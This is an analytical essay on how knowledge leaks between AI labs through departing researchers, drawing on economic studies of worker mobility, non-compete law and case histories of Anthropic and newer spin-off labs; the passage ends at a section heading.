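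If AI engineers behave like the minimill engineers, we'd expect them to swap advice on fixing a broken training run, which is useful to everyone and gives little advantage to a lab that keeps it secret. We'd also expect them to keep quiet about a method that puts their lab ahead. But the minimills' senior managers knew about the trading and approved of it, and von Hippel found that engineers in some other industries were more secretive. An AI researcher who shares know-how against company policy gets useful favours in return, while the employer suffers most of the harm, so researchers may trade even when it is bad for the lab.

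### A simple model of the leak

Most of these theories explain why knowledge gets out but not how long it takes. The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it helps show how much closing one route would achieve.

Suppose that a lab makes discoveries at a rate of a per month, and that each reaches a rival after an average delay of W months. At any time, the lab will on average have

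unshared discoveries = a × W

A lab that makes one discovery a month and keeps each one secret for four months will have about four secrets at any time. The same rule applies to customers in a shop. If one arrives every minute and each stays for ten minutes, there will be about ten in the shop.

A secret can get out in several ways, and it stops being a secret as soon as one of them succeeds. The delays therefore don't add up, but the rates do. Say that a discovery would take an average of 12 months to reach a rival through people alone, whether they found a company, change jobs or talk. All the other routes together, including publication, distillation, rediscovery and hacking, would take 6 months. In any month, people pass on a secret at a rate of 1/12 and the other routes at a rate of 1/6, so

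1/W = 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4

and the combined delay is 4 months. With one discovery a month, the lab has four secrets on average.

If the lab stops every leak through people, the other routes still work, so the delay rises from 4 months to 6 and the number of secrets from four to six. Both rise by half, although people had been the first to pass on only a third of the lab's secrets. If secrets instead took 6 months to leak through people and 12 through everything else, the combined delay would again start at 4 months, but stopping the leaks through people would triple it to 12. The gain from keeping staff quiet therefore depends heavily on how quickly the secrets would get out anyway. Doubling the pace of research, a, also doubles the number of secrets, even if W stays the same.

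This calculation doesn't give the length of the lab's lead, because the rival makes discoveries too. If both labs keep an equal number of equally useful secrets, neither is ahead because of them. A lab that stops its staff from talking to rivals may also learn less from those rivals.

The model assumes the routes are independent, which they probably aren't. A rival might need both the outputs of the leader's model and a former employee who can explain them. In that case, stopping departures would also slow distillation, and the delay would rise above 6 months. But a rival that can't hire the leader's researchers might put more effort into distillation, so the delay would rise by less.

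It also assumes constant rates, so a discovery that has stayed secret for two years is as likely to leak next month as one from last week. Real leaks may come in bursts. If a founding team left for a new competitor with all four secrets, the original lab would have no secrets from that competitor. Four months later, if leaks continued at the usual rate, it would have built up only about two and a half.

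Finally, the model treats every discovery as equally valuable. The steel engineers willingly discussed small improvements but kept quiet about anything vital. If AI researchers do the same, the secrets that leak early will mostly be minor, and a lab with only four left may still have its four most important secrets.

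## Statistical studies of what moving workers carry

The leak delays in that model were made up, but economists have tried to measure real ones in older industries. In 1985 Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms, the first systematic study of how fast different kinds of technical information reach rivals. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and they generally learned the details of a new product or process, including how it worked, within about a year.

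A company often can't tell when a rival has learned its secret, so some of these answers were probably guesses. Knowing how a product works is also only the first step towards making one. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured how long it took for one firm's scientific papers to be cited in another firm's papers, which includes the time it takes to build on an idea. The most common lag was 3.3 years. The same method gave a lag of 4.8 years for the same companies' technology.

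A citation lag starts at publication, so it leaves out any time the firm kept the work secret. Mansfield's figures leave out the time a rival needs to use what it has learned. Both measures therefore probably understate the full leak delay in those industries.

If AI knowledge moved that slowly, a lab could profit from each secret for more than a year. But apart from GPT-4's year at the top, no model has led Epoch AI's index for much longer than three months. So either AI secrets leak several times faster than industrial ones did, or the leader's secrets give it little advantage because rivals have plenty of their own, or leads mostly depend on other things, such as computing power and release dates. Faster leaks are plausible because a lab can try a new training method within days, whereas a manufacturer may have to build a new production line.

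### Following engineers through their patents

Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so economists use the citations to trace who learned from whom. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) examines whether the patents that cited important semiconductor inventions came mostly from nearby.

To see how such a test works, suppose Silicon Valley firms own 30% of all semiconductor patents. If ideas spread equally well everywhere, these firms would make about 30% of the citations to an invention from Silicon Valley. If they make 50%, something is helping the idea spread locally.

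Almeida and Kogut found that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. They also traced the careers of patent holders and found that knowledge was more local where engineers moved more between local firms. This fits the idea that engineers carry knowledge with them, but regions with frequent job changes may also have more conferences, shared suppliers and after-work drinks, which could spread knowledge too. Comparing regions can't easily separate these effects.

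*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed individual engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. It used a statistical method for counts, such as the number of times one firm's patents cite another's. The engineers built on their old employer's ideas more often than did colleagues at the new firm who had never worked for that employer. This is better evidence than a regional pattern, because the two groups worked for the same firm and differed in where they had worked before.

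It is still unclear whether the new firm as a whole learned anything. An engineer who cites his own earlier inventions may just be continuing his work there. But that could be enough for a frontier lab. A researcher who knows how to fix a particular kind of failed training run is useful from the first day, even if nobody else at the lab learns how to do it.

A bigger problem is that firms don't hire at random. *Markets for Inventors* used patents to study which IBM inventors other firms hired away, and found that it depended partly on the quality of an inventor's work. Citations help separate talent from inside knowledge, since a talented engineer who knows no secrets has no special reason to cite one particular company.

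But they don't help if the firm had already decided to enter the new field. Suppose a lab decides to build models that reason at length before answering, and then hires people from the company that did it first. The lab would have borrowed more from that company's published work even if it had hired no one, so its new employees would get credit for a change that caused their hiring.

Knowledge also travels back to the firm that lost the employee. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor firms became more likely to cite the patents of firms that had hired their staff. Perhaps old colleagues stay in touch, or perhaps a firm takes more interest in a competitor once its former employees work there. If a leading AI lab similarly learns more about a rival's work after losing a researcher to it, the departure may shorten the lab's lead by less than the knowledge that left would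 suggest.

Patents are a poor record of the knowledge that matters most to frontier labs. A patent makes an invention public, so a lab that wants to keep an algorithm secret has good reason not to file one. Patent citations also can't capture unwritten knowledge, such as a colleague's sense of when to abandon an experiment. These studies therefore probably miss much of what AI researchers carry. But semiconductor engineers must also have carried unwritten knowledge, and the studies found effects without measuring it.

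### What happens when the law restricts moves

Researchers can also test whether moves matter by comparing places where workers can leave freely with places where they can't. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) studied how often people in the computer industry changed employers. *AI Spillover is Different* cites this work as evidence that California's ban on non-compete clauses greatly increased movement between technology firms and helped Silicon Valley form.

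California also differs from other states in many other ways, including its leading universities and abundant venture capital, so a high rate of job changes there could have causes other than the law. The region's success may even cause the movement, since engineers will change jobs more often, regardless of their contracts, when dozens of new firms in one valley are trying to hire them.

In 1985 Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-compete clauses. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) uses the repeal as a natural experiment. Because the repeal was unintended, it is unlikely to have been a response to something that inventors or their employers were already doing.

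The logic is simple to show with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of inventors changed employers each year before the accident, both in Michigan and in states whose law stayed the same. Afterwards, the figure is 9% in Michigan and 12% elsewhere. A comparison of Michigan with its own past would suggest that the law reduced moves by one percentage point. But moves elsewhere rose by two points, and without the accident Michigan would presumably have followed them. The estimated effect is therefore

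(9 − 10) − (12 − 10) = −3 percentage points

This calculation works only if Michigan would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other states. The state depends heavily on car makers, so a few bad years for the car industry could look like an effect of the law.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found that enforcing noncompete clauses reduces movement between firms. The size of the effect may vary a lot between groups of workers. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun) cites a 2023 study by Shi in which executives who had signed such clauses were only about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year.

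The Michigan study is the closest to an experiment in this literature, but it tests only whether people move. A study of whether departures shorten leads would also have to test whether Michigan firms stayed ahead of their competitors for longer after the state accidentally made noncompete clauses enforceable. A similar test of frontier labs would be difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where they have never been able to rely on these clauses.

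### Where AI workers go

For AI workers, the best data come from job histories rather than patents. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades by linking their publications to Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Moves out of universities sped up around 2017, the year researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The increase came mostly from young researchers joining large, long-established companies.

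Researchers who moved to industry permanently published 65% fewer papers a year. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, as most had hardly patented anything before. Their chance of patenting at all rose by only six percentage points. Some may have moved because they were already tired of writing papers, so the new job may not explain the whole fall in publications.

This shift probably makes departures more important. When a university researcher discovers something, every lab can read about it. If she makes the same discovery at a company that doesn't publish it, a rival may have to hire her, talk to her or work it out independently. Companies compete hard for these people. Among AI researchers in industry, the earnings of the top 1% rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, adjusted for inflation. But we can't tell from a high salary whether the employer is paying for what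 someone knows or for how clever she is.

Li, Zheng and colleagues mapped moves between companies in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). They started with about 535 million job records from 58 countries and built yearly networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Each company is a point in the network, and each move is a link from the old employer to the new one. A move counts as an AI move if the person left an AI job.

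AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Among companies that hired AI workers, the top tenth hired 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers the share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than ordinary hiring. Part of the increase may reflect a growing market, because the largest companies can't take a very big share when most companies hire only one or two people. In 2010 the Southeast Asian network had only eight companies that hired AI workers, and each hired the same number.

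Li and colleagues also tested whether past hiring attracts more hiring. In their model,

a company's chance of making the next hire ∝ (its past hires)^α

If α is 1, a company with ten times as many past hires is ten times as likely to make the next one. In the United States, the estimated α is 1.046 for AI workers, which makes that company about 11 times as likely, compared with 0.965 and about nine times for other workers. The difference is real but modest. The model also can't distinguish between AI workers following other AI workers and both generations being attracted by the same high pay.

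Even so, the companies at the core of the network changed quite often. Li and colleagues scored each company with PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts many workers, especially from other high-scoring companies. They defined the core as the top tenth of companies by this score.

| Market | AI core: companies still in it a year later | Core for other workers: companies still in it a year later |
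|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

These are percentages of companies, so they don't measure how many researchers quit each year. Much of the difference could be due to small numbers rather than to leading positions in AI being unusually insecure. There are far fewer AI moves than other moves, so a handful of hires can push a company into or out of the core. Southeast Asia had the smallest AI network in 2010 and has by far the highest turnover, as we'd expect if chance played a large part.

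The core also includes far more companies than the AI frontier. The 2022 American network had 2,255 companies, so its core contained roughly 225. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple were at the top, but Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten. A bank that drops from 220th place to 230th leaves the core without affecting who builds the best models.

Li and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's PageRank in the network was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the next year, controlling for the company's assets and its numbers of AI and other employees. Enterprise value is roughly what it would cost to buy the whole company, including its debts.

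They then looked at companies whose rank had jumped sharply, and matched each one with a similar company in the same industry whose rank had not. After the jump, the companies that rose were worth about 10% more than their matches. Their revenue rose too, but the evidence of higher profits was weaker.

One explanation is that the new hires brought useful knowledge. Li and colleagues also suggest another, that a company with improving prospects attracts both good workers and investors. Once they allowed for the other factors, companies with more AI workers were worth slightly less. Since it would be strange to conclude from this that AI workers destroy value, the result for PageRank should not be read as proof that they bring it with them.

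### Whether the new employer gains

Wang, Feng and Sun come closer to the question of knowledge by asking where a company's new AI workers came from. If experience travels, people from companies that do a lot of AI should be more useful than people from companies that do little. For each company, they calculated

AI pool = sum over former employers of (AI share of that employer's staff × its share of the company's AI hires)

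Suppose a retailer has hired ten AI workers in the past five years. Eight came from a bank where 1% of the staff work on AI, and two came from a software company where 6% do. The retailer's AI pool is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6%, or 2%. If all ten had come from the software company, the pool would be 6%.

They then estimated how sales depend on this number for 3,502 listed American companies, controlling for each company's capital, materials, AI staff and other staff. The estimated effect was small. Doubling the AI pool was associated with about 0.35% more sales from the same resources, or $3.5 million for a company that sells $1 billion a year.

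The claim that AI workers spread two to three times as much productivity as other information technology (IT) workers depends on adjusting for each group's share of the workforce. The raw effect of AI hiring was about 0.5%, compared with the 2% to 3% that earlier studies found for IT. But IT workers make up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers about 0.2%. Dividing each effect by the group's share gives 2.5 for AI and between 1 and 1.5 for IT, so the adjusted effect for AI is 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

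When Wang, Feng and Sun included both groups in the same calculation, the AI effect fell to 0.2% and the IT effect was 0.5%. The same division would give a ratio of four. AI hires seem to bring more per person than IT hires, but the exact multiple isn't reliable.

The estimate also depends heavily on the difference between companies that hired AI workers and those that hired none, because the company had no AI pool in 86% of the yearly records. Well-run companies may be more likely to hire AI workers, and would probably sell more anyway. Wang, Feng and Sun compared companies within the same industry but did not compare each company with its own past, because most companies keep hiring from the same places.

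To deal with this, they used instruments, which affect whom a company hires but have no other connection with its sales. If sales still rise and fall with the part of hiring that an instrument predicts, the hiring is more likely to be the cause.

The first instrument was the strictness of non-compete law in the states where a company's AI hires had worked before. Ohio's rules, for example, may affect whether a Texan retailer can hire an engineer from Ohio, but Ohio lawmakers don't set them with the retailer's sales in mind. The second instrument was the average AI pool of the companies that the company hired from. If a retailer recruits from a bank that has recruited from AI-heavy companies, the retailer will tend to get people with more AI experience. Both instruments gave slightly larger effects than the simple comparison.

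The first instrument has a weakness, because a company can't control state law but can influence its score by choosing which states to recruit from. A company good enough to attract engineers from California will score differently from one that can only recruit locally, and it may also sell more for reasons unrelated to AI. Wang, Feng and Sun repeated the analysis without California-based companies and got similar results, but the remaining companies could still hire Californians. The second instrument has a similar problem, since better companies can probably recruit from better-connected employers.

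Wang, Feng and Sun's most surprising finding is that the gains came only from hiring people who had worked at certain kinds of companies. Hiring from companies with flat hierarchies, or from companies that constantly test new products on customers, was associated with higher sales. After allowing for that, the AI pool made no clear difference. The researchers think that people at such companies do a wider variety of work and therefore learn more that is useful elsewhere. When they included both traits in the same calculation, only a flat hierarchy was still associated with higher sales.

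This would be interesting if true, because frontier labs run many experiments and some have few layers of management. But the measure of flatness is odd. Wang, Feng and Sun define it as a company's number of employees divided by its number of management levels. A company with 100,000 employees and ten levels would score 10,000, yet the scores in their summary run only from 0 to 12, and 12 is also the largest number of levels a company can have in their classification.

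They may have rescaled the scores without saying so. But if the scores are counts of levels, the result means the opposite, that workers from more hierarchical companies brought larger gains. The definition as written isn't much better, since it makes almost every very large company look flat. This finding shouldn't be given much weight until someone checks it.

### Who is missing from the data

Both studies of job records identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords. Wang, Feng and Sun removed about 135,000 false matches, including French speakers who had written "j'ai" ("I have") and people who had used "CV" to mean a résumé instead of computer vision. This left about 1.2 million AI workers.

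Li and colleagues used a list of 213 terms that includes "semiconductor" and "virtual reality", so a technician in a chip factory can count as an AI worker. The list also includes "Claude" and "Gemini". No AI model had been released under either name by the end of 2022, when their data stop, so any matches must refer to something else. Such mistakes may not change the broad trends much, but they show how different the typical "AI worker" in these studies is from someone who trains frontier models.

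The more serious gap is that Li and colleagues include only companies listed on a stock exchange, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic between 2010 and 2022. The network therefore omits the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, as well as anyone who left Google for either company. Li and colleagues also treat all the companies under one owner as a single employer, so the data don't count a move between Google's two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, as a job change.

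Wang, Feng and Sun include private companies and universities as former employers, but they measure gains only at listed companies. They could in principle detect what Microsoft gained by hiring someone from OpenAI, but not OpenAI's gains from its own hires. Their data stop in 2023, before the lead on Epoch AI's index began to change every few weeks. They found that the effect of AI hiring increased after 2021, so an average over the whole period may understate how much AI workers carry now.

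Sales and company value are also poor measures of the quality of a lab's models, since an employee who improves a supermarket's demand forecasts may raise its sales without knowing anything that would interest a frontier lab.

Better records would help but might not settle the question. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and one person who knows why a rival's largest training run succeeded could matter more than a thousand ordinary hires. That person's move would barely change an average over thousands of companies.

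## Case histories of labs founded by departing researchers

An average also doesn't show the rare departure that changes an industry. The most famous one produced Fairchild Semiconductor, whose eight founders left Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in California in 1957. William Shockley had recently won a Nobel Prize for his part in inventing the transistor, but he was a difficult manager, and he had moved his staff from silicon transistors, which the eight still wanted to make, to a more complicated device. A camera and instrument company provided about $1.4 million to start Fairchild. Within a year Fairchild was selling transistors to IBM, while Shockley's company never made a profit.

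Fairchild then lost people in the same way. Two of the eight, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left in 1968 to found Intel, and another group of departing employees founded AMD the following year. AI founders like to claim a similar lineage. When four senior Google researchers founded a company called Discovery Loop in August 2026, their investor pitch included a slide of people who had worked in their Google teams and later founded companies. According to The AI Corner, the slide lists founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The four were seeking investment, which gave them an incentive to count generously.

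Fairchild differs from frontier AI labs in how much money it needed. Its eight founders started with roughly $16 million in today's prices, so most of what they needed to compete with Shockley was knowledge they already had. Nobody could start a frontier lab on that budget now, however much they knew.

### Anthropic

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic early the next year. Press accounts usually list seven founders: Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Fletcher and Khan also call the former OpenAI engineer Ben Mann a co-founder.

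This group had done much of the work behind OpenAI's early language models. Brown was the lead author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model that first showed how much a language model could do if it was simply made very large. Kaplan and McCandlish led a study of how models improve with size, which found that the loss follows

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. That sounds small, but it held over a huge range, and it meant that a lab could estimate how good a model would be before paying to train it.

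Amodei has said in interviews that the group believed larger models would keep getting better and that someone had to work seriously on making them safe. He has also said that they didn't leave over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and that it is unproductive to try to argue people out of their vision for a company. This account fits the theory that spin-offs come from disagreements much better than the theory that employees leave to profit from a secret. OpenAI's announcement said that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, which was true for about two years.

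| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic announces $124 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and others |
| December 2021 | It publishes research on models of up to 52 billion parameters, under a third of GPT-3's size |
| April 2022 | It raises $580 million, mostly from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX |
| Summer 2022 | It finishes training the first Claude but doesn't release it |
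| Early 2023 | Google invests about $300 million and supplies computing, and Anthropic releases Claude in March |
| Late 2023 | Amazon promises up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion, along with access to their chips |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus overtakes GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index (the public could use it from March 4) |

It therefore took Anthropic about two years to release a model and three to set a record.

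Some of what the founders knew was already public. OpenAI had published both the GPT-3 paper and the study of how models scale, so any company could have acted on them in 2020, but few did. Unlike people who had only read the papers, the founders had run training at that scale and were confident enough in the results to bet a company on them. They also knew how to work with each other. This helps explain how a company with a few dozen employees could train a 52-billion-parameter model within a year.

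Anthropic's founders can't have taken the recipe for GPT-4 with them, because it didn't exist when they left OpenAI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and said when it launched the model that it had spent the previous two years rebuilding all of its training software. Whatever Anthropic used to beat GPT-4 must have come from its own work, published papers, later recruits or gossip. Some of it was certainly Anthropic's own work, such as constitutional AI, a method it published in 2022 in which a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a list of written principles.

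Anthropic was far behind OpenAI at first and caught up as it raised money and bought computing power. If inside knowledge had been the main constraint, Anthropic should have been closest to OpenAI in 2021, when its founders' knowledge was fresh, and then fallen behind as that knowledge went out of date. The public record exaggerates the early gap, because Anthropic held back the first Claude for more than six months. The founders' knowledge also helped Anthropic raise the money, since investors probably wouldn't have given $124 million to seven people who hadn't built GPT-3.

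OpenAI's year-long lead with GPT-4 would probably have ended in early 2024 even without the labs founded by departing researchers. Google released Gemini Ultra that February, and it was roughly level with GPT-4 on many tests.

Anthropic has since made more difference to OpenAI's lead. In late September 2026 its best model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, and Google's was twelve points behind. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have been about ten months ahead of Google. The release of Gemini 4 Argon in October cut that gap to two and a half months. This calculation ignores other rivals and assumes that OpenAI and Google would have done just as well if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI might have been further ahead with them.

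Anthropic has shortened leads mainly by becoming another frontier lab, years after its founders left OpenAI. In the usual picture of a leak, by contrast, a rival learns a lab's new secret within a few months.

### Five later labs

Other founders have tried to do the same, with mixed results. The table below compares five of the best-known labs. The sums for Safe Superintelligence come from Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), which cites The Economist. BusinessLive's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025) describes the origins of Thinking Machines Lab. The entries on frontier models for both companies come from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that in August 2026 was still estimating when each would have its first frontier model.

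| Lab and founding date | Where the founders came from | Capital | Frontier-level model | Founders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, 2022 | DeepMind and LinkedIn | About $1.5 billion | Claimed to be close to GPT-4 after two years | Two of three, to Microsoft in March 2024 |
| xAI, March 2023 | Elon Musk, with researchers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere | About $12 billion by the end of 2024, and much more since | Grok 3, after about two years | At least six of twelve by February 2026 |
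| Mistral, April 2023 | DeepMind and Meta | About €2.8 billion by late 2025 | Never in first place | None of three by early 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | OpenAI and Apple | $8 billion | None by August 2026 | One of three, to Meta |
| Thinking Machines Lab, February 2025 | Mostly OpenAI | $2 billion in its first round | None by August 2026 | At least three, to Meta and OpenAI |

xAI is the only one of the five that clearly reached the frontier, and it had by far the most money. It built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in about four months. Its founders were very experienced, but so were Inflection's. In March 2024 Inflection said that its newest model nearly matched GPT-4. Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff that same month, which suggests that being nearly as good as the leader wasn't much of a business.

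It is difficult to tell whether Safe Superintelligence has a frontier model. Its founder Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the company's only product will be a safe AI far more intelligent than people, and it isn't selling anything in the meantime. In a podcast quoted in Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, he said only that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them. FutureSearch counts a lab that releases nothing as having a frontier model if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that it has one. But a lab that keeps its secrets well could have one without meeting that standard.

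Thinking Machines is the best test of how much recent inside knowledge helps a new lab. Its founder, Mira Murati, was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, and BusinessLive reports that nearly two-thirds of her team had also worked at OpenAI. They left more than a year after GPT-4's release, so they presumably knew most of what OpenAI had learned from building it and some of OpenAI's later work. That knowledge wasn't enough for them to produce a frontier model within eighteen months. Their first product, Tinker, helps researchers adapt open-weight models that other companies have trained.

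Anthropic hadn't released a model after eighteen months either, so it's too early to call Thinking Machines a failure. But Anthropic had finished training the first Claude by then. It also had an easier target, because OpenAI, then the leader, took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Founders who leave again

Anthropic's seven founders were all still at the company in 2025, but many later labs have lost founders quickly. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, went to Meta in late 2025. Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with founding team member Sam Schoenholz. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two other researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI.

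Like Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence and H Company have lost co-founders. Verdict reports that Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in June 2025, after Meta had tried to buy the company. H Company, which former DeepMind employees founded in France, raised $220 million and lost three of its five co-founders over what they called "operational differences".

Kahn and Goldman give several likely reasons for the departures. Even a start-up with $2 billion can match the cash pay at Meta, Google and OpenAI for only a few people. Its shares may one day be worth a fortune, but shares in Google are worth something now. Big labs also buy so many chips that Nvidia serves them first, so a researcher at a new lab may have to wait to run an experiment. One former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything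 else. The researcher also mentioned frustration over the lack of a clear product plan, but thought the company had largely dealt with it.

Low (2026) writes that technology companies have offered more than $300 million to hire AI experts. Anthropic's founders had no such offers in 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models. Their loyalty may reflect how strongly they believed in the company, but they also gave up much less money by staying.

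Founders who return to their old lab bring back what they learned elsewhere. OpenAI regained three experienced researchers who had spent a year seeing how another lab worked, and whatever they had taught their colleagues stayed at Thinking Machines. Both companies may have learned something, but only Thinking Machines lost part of its founding team. If a founding team is valuable partly because its members know how to work together, losing three of them is worse than losing three other good engineers. Losing founders can also frighten investors, so a large lab has a reason to hire a competitor's founders even if it doesn't particularly need them.

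### The neolab wave

Investors have kept funding these labs despite the departures. The Economist, as cited by Singh, counted 29 neolabs founded over two years that had raised a combined $23 billion. At most ten of them (fewer than 35%) had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

Other counts are much higher. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* gives more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. The investment firm Leonis Capital counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an article on how investors value them. Yet The Economist's and Leonis's figures both average about $790 million per lab, so they seem to differ mostly in what they include. Leonis includes robotics companies and labs that apply AI to science. Radical Ventures invests in neolabs, so it presumably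 has an interest in making the trend look big.

Whichever count is right, we shouldn't read these sums as the value of the secrets that founders bring with them, because investors may be paying for knowledge, talent, fame or the hope that someone else will pay more next year. Leonis compares pricing a neolab to an auction of people leaving large companies, in which the price depends on who founded the lab, who is willing to join and how eager other investors are. A biotechnology start-up also spends years without revenue, but investors can adjust its price after each clinical trial it has to pass, and a neolab has no such checkpoints.

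Nvidia has another motive, since it sells chips to most AI developers and benefits from having more of them, even if most fail. Palazzolo reports in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia put $800 million into a $2 billion round for Reflection AI, more than any other investor. Nvidia later invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, according to Singh.

### What the neolabs want to build

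A new lab can shorten the lead at the general frontier only if it competes there, and many neolabs don't plan to. Reflection AI wants to compete there. StartupCafe's *Goana după AI* says that its founders, both from DeepMind, hoped to release a frontier language model in 2026 as an open alternative to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. One of them, Misha Laskin, had led work on reward modelling (training a system to judge a model's answers) for Google's Gemini, which is directly useful experience for building a rival. As of August, FutureSearch still didn't credit Reflection with a frontier model.

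Ineffable Intelligence has a more unusual plan. David Silver, one of DeepMind's first employees, founded it in London after leading the team behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He strongly believes in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Silver thinks language models are limited by what people already know, because they learn first from human writing and then from human opinions of their answers (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

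In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played its most famous move, which expert commentators were sure was a mistake but which later proved key to winning. If those experts had been grading its moves, they would have taught it not to play that one. Silver therefore wants a system that learns from its own experience instead of from human judgment.

Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it added six people it calls co-founders, four of them from DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Three of the four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II in 2019. A spin-off can evidently keep recruiting a team from its parent for months after the founder leaves. But Ineffable has less use than Reflection for any secrets about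 how Google trains Gemini, because it plans to do something different. If Silver is right and Ineffable overtakes the leading labs, it will be mainly because of an idea he has defended in public for years.

Mirendil is a spin-off founded by Behnam Neyshabur, who led a team working on scientific reasoning at Anthropic, and Harsh Mehta. Both left Anthropic in December 2025. They want to use AI to advance fields such as biology and materials science, according to The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that the company raised $200 million in June 2026. That is more than Anthropic raised in its first round, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a frontier model in 2026. Even if Mirendil's founders know some of Anthropic's most valuable secrets, they may do little to shorten Anthropic's lead unless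 they pass those secrets on to someone with more computing power.

Several other labs are specialised. Humans& wants to help people collaborate, Periodic Labs wants to automate scientific research, and Flapping Airplanes is trying to train models on less data. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is working on systems that understand the physical world. According to Verdict, LeCun reportedly felt he couldn't pursue this properly at a company so focused on language models. Some of these ideas could still matter a lot for general-purpose frontier models. A lab that found a way to train on a tenth of the data could sell the method to OpenAI or use it to compete.

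Discovery Loop is harder to classify because it presents itself as a company for science and engineering, but its first task is one that every frontier lab is also working on. Its chief executive, Jeff Dean, was Google's chief scientist and had worked there since 1999. His co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, and the four have worked together for 14 to 30 years, according to Jacobs and Dean in *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop*. They want to automate the whole research cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it. They are starting with machine learning, and the company will be its own first customer.

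The company's early weeks show unusually clearly what departing researchers can take with them. Dean and Ghemawat designed much of the software that lets Google spread its work across huge numbers of computers, including MapReduce and Bigtable (Kumar, *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*, 2026). They had to leave the code behind, but according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), the new team began by building its own system for tracking changes to code, distributed file system and scheduler for assigning tasks to servers. Google has published papers on several of its systems, so another start-up could in principle do the same, but it would probably take longer without people who had built such systems and seen how they fail.

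On December 2, 2026, Discovery Loop announced that it had raised $1.2 billion and had a team of 43. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that the company has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Dean also claims that each person there is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows. Infobae points out that he gave no data to support this. He also did not say how many of the loops had improved anything.

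Discovery Loop didn't disclose its valuation. It had earlier planned to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. A few weeks later, when the company still had no product, Business Insider reported talks at $50 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*.

### Parents that invest in their spin-offs

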